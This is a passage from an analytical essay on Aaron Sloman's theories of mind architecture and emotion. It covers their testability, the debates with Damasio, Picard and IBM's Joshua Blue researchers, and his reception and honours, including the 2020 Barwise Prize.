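Sloman answers that the objection relies on too narrow an idea of science. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be refutable by observation. In the second chapter of *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), and again in 2004, Sloman argues that science also has to discover what is possible and explain how it is possible. He considers this the deeper part of science and calls the search for laws about what happens when, or what correlates with what, "shallow science".

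His argument depends on the difference between universal and existential claims. "All metals are solid at room temperature" is a universal claim. One counterexample refutes it, but solid examples prove it only if we know that we have checked every metal. "Some metal is liquid at room temperature" is an existential claim. Mercury proves it, and finding solid metals does not refute it, because a liquid one may exist elsewhere. Popper's test therefore suits universal claims and excludes unrestricted existential ones, even though existential claims can be true, important and conclusively established.

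The two kinds are also connected. Refuting a law means showing that something it forbids has occurred. Sloman also argues that the search for laws, which limit what is possible, presupposes some knowledge of the possibilities. His examples from physics include Newton's discovery that a prism can split white light into colours and the 1919 observation that the sun's gravity can bend starlight.

The starlight example helps Sloman less than it appears to. The observation did show that light can bend near the sun, but it became famous because Einstein's theory had predicted the angle, and a different angle would have counted against the theory. Popper used it as a model of a risky prediction. H-CogAff makes no comparable numerical prediction about how often grief should interrupt a mourner's thoughts.

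Applying the reply to emotion raises a further difficulty, because nobody doubts that grief and anxiety are possible. An architectural theory adds the claim that a particular design could produce them. This is still an existential claim, and one working program could establish it. But Sloman warns that it can be hard to check whether an example fits its description, especially when the description uses concepts that are not yet generally understood. For example, the MINDER program exists and its attention gets disrupted, but it is an example of something in human emotional life only if one already accepts perturbance as a good account of that life.

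Even if MINDER became anxious in every sense that mattered, this would show only that a mind could work this way. A working plane does not show how a pigeon flies. The further claim that people have this architecture needs ordinary empirical evidence.

At the symposium where Sloman presented his 2004 paper, Dean Petters instead appealed to the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos thought that scientists should judge a whole research programme over time rather than abandon a theory at the first contrary result. A programme's members protect a core of ideas and revise a belt of additional hypotheses. The programme is progressive if its revisions lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be correct, and degenerating if they only patch up failures.

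This is a fairer standard for a project that Sloman always described as unfinished. It also allows his core idea, that mental states depend on architecture, to survive even if a particular diagram is wrong. But Lakatos eventually requires successful new predictions, and Sloman's programme has produced few. For instance, when Sloman redrew the schema so that perception and action overlapped, he made it more accurate by accommodating a point that the psychologist James Gibson had made in 1966, but he didn't predict anything new. Beaudoin's work on sleep came closer to a new prediction.

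### What could count against each part

The objection is strongest against the CogAff schema if we treat the schema as a theory of minds, but Sloman mostly treats it as a way of describing them. A way of describing minds doesn't have to rule anything out, but it can still be bad if its categories don't match the differences that matter or if researchers can't agree on how to apply them. Some researchers, for example, use "deliberative" for the simple competition between options that Sloman calls only "proto-deliberative". Such disagreements can make two descriptions of the same animal look like rival theories.

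Sloman hopes that a better schema will one day generate an overview of possible minds, something like a much more complex periodic table. Mendeleev's table earned much of its credit because he could use its gaps to predict the approximate weight and density of undiscovered elements. The CogAff grid is still far from this, since an empty box indicates only that some mechanism of a certain general kind might go there.

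H-CogAff, by contrast, is about people, so evidence could count against it. Sloman accepts that an architecture brains could not implement is not the human one, however well it runs on a computer. His classes of emotion also suggest tests. If apprehension needs deliberation and being startled does not, people who have lost the ability to imagine future events should become less apprehensive about them but still jump at a loud noise. If tertiary emotions need meta-management, damage to people's control of their own attention should change grief and infatuation more than simple fright. To make these into proper tests, researchers would need to measure deliberation and meta-management independently of the emotions, and to decide in advance which results would count as failures, since it is always possible to add another mechanism afterwards.

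Single programs are the easiest to test, because each either works as designed or doesn't. Sloman values the failures, which often reveal that the designer had misunderstood the problem. But a program's success may be due to any of the many details that the theory does not specify. To learn whether MINDER handles motives as people do, researchers would have to give people a similar task, add babies one at a time, and compare when the human and simulated carers are interrupted, what they forget and how long they take to recover. They would also have to test a simpler scheduler, without insistence or a filter, in the same way. If it matched the human results equally well, those results would give no reason to prefer Sloman's architecture.

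## Reception in affective computing and cognitive architecture research, and honours

The shortage of working programs also affected how other researchers received Sloman's ideas. In the volume in his honour, Boden writes that his work was under-appreciated for many years because it did not fit intellectual fashions. British AI researchers, who could argue with him in person, always respected him, as did the American pioneers of the field, but younger Americans knew his work less well. He published relatively little, partly because he spent so much time helping others with their research, and most of what he published was philosophy.

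### Out of fashion

Sloman's approach to vision was the first part of his work to lose favour. POPEYE, his vision program, worked partly from whole words down to dots. In the late 1970s, David Marr persuaded much of the field to work in the opposite direction, from the image on the retina up to a three-dimensional description of the scene. Marr's approach fitted the fact that people can locate and describe objects unlike any they have seen before, which Sloman had not stressed. But Marr's followers said little about what an animal wants to do with what it sees, which Sloman considered the point of vision. Sloman's approach became unfashionable very quickly, and he lost his research funding. He also blames the decline on a general move from specialised AI programming languages to languages such as Pascal and C, which he thinks may later have kept some people from using SimAgent too.

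Sloman's work on emotion came too early. Few AI researchers took an interest in emotion before the 1990s, and younger American researchers dismissed any theory that had not been programmed. Boden thinks they were wrong, because a design has to be worked out before it can be programmed, but she accepts that Sloman could not give them what they wanted.

Most philosophers knew little about AI and thought that science was irrelevant to their subject. In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman told them that within a few years they would be "professionally incompetent" if they stayed ignorant of computing, which did not win them over. In the late 1980s, when Boden was compiling an anthology on the philosophy of AI, one of the publisher's advisers told her to drop Sloman's paper on motives and emotions as "unrepresentative" and "irrelevant", but she kept it.

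Boden's explanation flatters Sloman, because it implies that he was mostly right too soon. But some early readers took the 1978 book seriously and still had objections. Hofstadter (1980) wrote a twelve-page *Book Review* for the American Mathematical Society, and the philosopher Stephen Stich reviewed the book the following year. According to Sloman's notes to the online edition, both criticised the chapter on explaining what is possible. Sloman still uses that chapter to answer the charge that his framework can't be tested. He published a reply to Stich more than thirty years after the review.

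John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was a more sympathetic reader. In draft notes for a *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he wrote that he mainly agreed with Sloman's claims about how AI should change philosophy, but did not think Sloman could yet support them well enough to influence many other philosophers. McCarthy wanted the argument to succeed, so his doubts suggest that fashion was only part of the problem.

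### What the 1981 paper argued

Sloman gained readers when emotion became a popular research topic in the 1990s, but many of them credited him with a claim he rejects. In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), Sloman and Croucher started from motives, arguing that when something fulfils or violates a motive, in reality or in imagination, it can disturb processes that other motives have started. Understanding emotions therefore requires studying motives and the architecture of the whole mind.

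Sloman later argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs something like an alarm mechanism to interrupt what it is doing. In his account, any robot with such mechanisms could get into states in which one process disrupts another, including emotional states. He concluded that mechanisms needed for intelligence make emotions possible.

The paper does not imply that intelligence needs emotions, though many readers thought it did. A petrol engine makes noise, but a car doesn't need the noise to move.

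Sloman had already stated the weaker version of his claim in *Emotions* (1990), a post to an online discussion group. He wrote that intelligent agents need mechanisms that "INCIDENTALLY" can generate emotional states, and he credited the key idea to Herbert Simon. He also distinguished having an emotion from feeling it, and said that feeling it requires a system to monitor itself. He thought the full human range of emotions, including nausea, would require a body like ours or a simulation of its feedback, but that an almost disembodied intelligence could be excited about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it failed.

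Sloman blames the misreading on wishful thinking, but his own writing probably contributed. The title of the 1981 paper predicts that robots will have emotions, and he wrote in his 1978 book that intelligent robots will sometimes have to feel a need for great urgency. Even Boden, who had known him for fifty years, summarises the book as arguing that emotion is integral to intelligence. She had read the paper on grief similarly.

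### Damasio, Picard and the car horn

The claim that intelligence needs emotions became popular mainly through Antonio Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994), which relied heavily on two patients. Phineas Gage was a capable foreman until an explosion in 1848 drove an iron bar through his head, after which he could not settle on any plan. Elliot, a successful businessman, had damage to the same general area of the brain from a tumour and an operation. He still did well on IQ tests, but he could not recognise priorities, and he lost his job, money and family. Both men had also lost certain emotional reactions.

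In *Damasio's Error* (2009), Sloman uses a car to illustrate his objection that both losses may have had a common cause. Damage to the battery stops the horn from working and the car from starting, but a car can start without a working horn.

Sloman says he first made this criticism in papers from 1998 and 1999, and that even people who had read them kept citing Damasio's argument with approval. His example is the psychologist Susan Blackmore, who summarised Damasio's theories in a 2003 textbook without noticing the fallacy and later agreed it was one. He thinks intelligent people miss the flaw because they want to believe that reason is overvalued.

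Sloman offers no direct evidence for this diagnosis, and there is another possible explanation. Damasio also had a theory that emotion guides choice through "somatic markers", signals the brain uses to represent the state of the body. Readers convinced by the theory could accept the conclusion even if the two cases did not prove it. Sloman acknowledges that the conclusion might still be true, but he also objects to the theory. He doubts that signals about the body could express what each feeling is about, as when someone admires a man's courage but is jealous of his wealth. Grief and ambition also last for months or years, while bodily states come and go.

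Rosalind Picard quoted Damasio with approval in *Affective Computing* (1997), a founding book of the field that studies how computers might recognise, express or have emotions. Sloman reviewed it in *AI Magazine* in 1999, and Picard replied in the same issue. Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck quote his central point in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (2002): "mechanisms required for intelligence sometimes produce emotions." Sloman also argued that tertiary emotions need not involve any bodily change.

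If Sloman was right that some emotions don't involve the body, this limited what Picard could do, because she wanted computers to detect users' feelings partly from bodily changes such as the stress response. Alvarado and colleagues side with Picard, saying that Sloman was thinking only of strong reactions of this kind, while her reply described a much wider range of emotional experience. They add that guilt, one of his examples of an emotion without bodily involvement, does come with a measurable stress response.

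The evidence about guilt helps Picard's practical project, since a sensor only has to detect something that usually accompanies the emotion. It is less damaging to Sloman's theory, because a person can feel guilty about something for years, and a stress response during an experiment does not show that the body stays in that state whenever the guilt is dormant.

### The IBM critique

Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck challenged Sloman's account of emotion in more detail in an IBM research report. They were designing Joshua Blue, a program meant to acquire common sense and language from experience, as a child does. They called his proposed architecture "an extremely valuable contribution to the field" and said its "deserved widespread influence" was a reason to look closely at what he said about emotion. This praise carries some weight because they disagreed with him on the main point, although critics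 also have a reason to present their target as important.

Alvarado and colleagues argue that emotion has to be a working component of the architecture. Without it, they say, a designer has to anticipate every conflict between processes and specify how the system should respond. A general emotional mechanism would instead mark experiences as good or bad relative to the system's goals, so that the system could respond sensibly to unforeseen situations. The mechanism would also coordinate the layers and help the system acquire new goals. They accept that if a designer has already specified all the responses, Sloman is right to ask what emotion would add.

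They also cite experiments in which psychologists change people's moods and then give them a mental task. Mood affects memory, perception and attention, and a good mood can help people solve problems. They say alarms and competition for limited resources do not explain this benefit well.

In Joshua Blue, each concept in a large network has a valence, a value between negative and positive. The system also has an overall valence, which works like a mood. Activation spreads more easily to concepts whose valence matches the mood, so when the mood is negative, the system tends to recall bad experiences, as people do. A second quantity, arousal, controls how narrowly the system focuses its attention. The designers built in only two motives, to seek pleasure and to avoid pain.

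Sloman's 2004 paper and his essay on Damasio do not mention the IBM report, but they suggest how he would answer it. He would probably first ask what "emotion" means in the report, which treats measuring emotion as much more important than defining it. The report describes emotion broadly, as a system that mobilises resources for our goals and tells us how well we are meeting them. Sloman could repeat his point that such a broad definition makes the claim trivial. He could also accept Joshua Blue's valences as a useful way to store preferences but refuse to call them emotions.

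This would make part of the dispute verbal, but the two sides also disagree about a matter of fact. Sloman says that people can learn to decide between conflicting motives calmly, even coldly, by following preferences or principles, and he cites his own experience. Alvarado and colleagues had already written that "emotionless cognition only appears to happen", because much emotion lies outside our awareness. Their argument is stronger here, since nobody can tell by introspection that an unconscious process is absent. But they also hold that a thought may involve emotion even when the thinker feels nothing and shows no noticeable bodily change. It is hard to see what they would accept as unemotional thought, so their theory, too, is hard to test.

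The experiments on mood show that emotion influences thinking. Sloman accepts this, and perturbance is itself an influence on attention. Alvarado and colleagues misdescribe him when they say that he gives emotion no direct causal role because he considers it a by-product. A by-product can still have effects, as thrashing does in his computer analogy. The benefits of a good mood are a bigger problem for him, because interruption does not explain them. He could reply that moods differ from emotions, but his architecture would still have to explain how good moods help.

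The two designs are also more alike than the argument suggests. Alvarado and colleagues expected what Sloman calls secondary and tertiary emotions to emerge from Joshua Blue's experience, and did not plan to build them in. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a mind needs a general underlying system of valence and arousal. Alvarado and colleagues could have tested this by comparing Joshua Blue with a version that lacked the system, but they report no such experiment.

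### Research programmes and collaborators

By 2002, Sloman's work on emotion had attracted interest from the US government. DARPA, the American military research agency, invited him to a small workshop on its new cognitive systems programme, where one of the introductory papers discussed his work. In the same year, someone from a US government-funded research centre phoned to ask him about modelling terrorists' emotions. Sloman said that this was beyond the state of the art, and according to Boden, the caller replied that everyone else he had contacted claimed to know how.

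In 2003, the European Union consulted Sloman and five other AI researchers about its cognitive systems initiative. It later funded CoSy, a robotics project in which Sloman took part, and then CogX (2008–2012), led by his Birmingham colleague Jeremy Wyatt. Boden says the demonstrations from both projects reflected only a small subset of Sloman's ideas.

British computing researchers voted to make "The Architecture of Brain and Mind" one of seven Grand Challenges, and Sloman joined the five-man committee in charge of it. Boden cites the vote in defence of her own high opinion of him. Two years earlier, a British science magazine had asked her which advance in her field people would be celebrating in fifty years, and she had chosen his approach to mental architecture. In her 2006 history of cognitive science, she listed about two dozen promising lines of research and said she would pick his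 if she had to choose one.

The vote shows that many researchers thought the subject important, but they could have voted for it without accepting Sloman's theory. Boden allows that some would rank Marvin Minsky's similar work higher. She is also far from neutral. She and Sloman were colleagues at Sussex for 27 years, she edited the series that included his 1978 book, and she calls him "a very dear friend". Their closeness makes her a good source on what happened to his work, but her ranking of it needs support from people with weaker ties to him.

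Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, wrote an article with Sloman and Push Singh for *AI Magazine* about designing architectures for human-level intelligence, which indicates that he took Sloman seriously as a colleague. It is harder to say how much the two men influenced each other, because Sloman describes their architectures as overlapping considerably and both had been thinking about whole minds for decades.

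Sloman also points to groups associated with the Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures Society, which study human-like architectures of the kind he recommended in 1978. Their work shows that the topic is less neglected than it was. But these researchers may not have got their goal from him, as several others, including Herbert Simon and John Anderson, had also proposed architectures for the whole mind.

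In 1998, the neuroscientist Melvyn Goodale and a co-author cited Sloman's 1989 paper on vision, which is clearer evidence of a connection outside AI. Goodale and David Milner had proposed that the brain has one visual pathway for guiding action and another for recognising objects. Some of their evidence came from people with brain damage, one of whom could recognise an envelope but not post it through a slot, while another could post it but not say what it was. Boden thinks that Goodale and his co-author still missed Sloman's main point, that vision involves many pathways dealing with different kinds of information. However, Sloman was describing kinds of processing, which need not correspond to separate routes in the brain.

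### The Barwise Prize and the 2014 volume

In 2020, Sloman won the Barwise Prize, which the American Philosophical Association awards through its committee on philosophy and computers. According to the University of Birmingham's *Professor receives prestigious award for research*, the prize recognises significant and sustained contributions to philosophy and computing. It is therefore a career award and does not imply that the committee endorsed any particular theory.

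In *Aaron Sloman Awarded the 2020 Barwise Prize*, the American Philosophical Association credits Sloman with influence on two points. One is his criticism of the idea that conscious machines must have an architecture like ours. This criticism fits the breadth of the CogAff schema. The other is the view that the human mind is not just computational but depends on particular chemical and physical features of the brain.

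The second point fits his earlier work less well. In his 1990 post, he said that a nearly disembodied intelligence could be disappointed if it had the right cognitive architecture. The emphasis on chemistry comes from his later research on how evolution produced new forms of information processing. In 2014, Boden described him as still asking whether chemical mechanisms can do things that an ordinary computer can't, or can't do quickly.

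The announcement does not mention emotion, although Boden says Sloman's work on it made him well known in AI. Much of the announcement concerns his attempt, begun in his doctoral thesis, to explain what Kant got right about mathematical knowledge. The American Philosophical Association also notes that although he considers himself primarily a philosopher, most of his followers and influence have been in computer science and AI. Boden had won the prize immediately before him, so the committee evidently valued the kind of philosophy they both did. In 2014, however, she wrote that many philosophers were as unwilling to take his work seriously as they had been in the 1970s.

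Wyatt and colleagues' 2014 volume grew out of a symposium in Sloman's honour at Birmingham in September 2011. Its contributors were largely people who already admired him, so it is weak evidence of how outsiders saw his theory. Khabaza's chapter describes an influence that did not depend on the theory. According to Petters's introduction, the chapter recounts how Poplog, a programming environment that Sloman and others developed at Sussex, became part of Clementine, a commercial system for finding patterns in data.

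Sloman also helped found the Cognitive Studies Programme at Sussex in the early 1970s. Boden, another of its founders, calls it the world's first academic programme to combine AI with philosophy, psychology and linguistics. He later advised the British government's Alvey Programme, which encouraged universities and industry to share AI research, and helped persuade it to cover vision and neural networks as well as logic programming and expert systems. From 2009 he was heavily involved in a campaign to improve computing lessons in British schools. He wanted pupils to use programming to understand the mind and to spend less time making apps.
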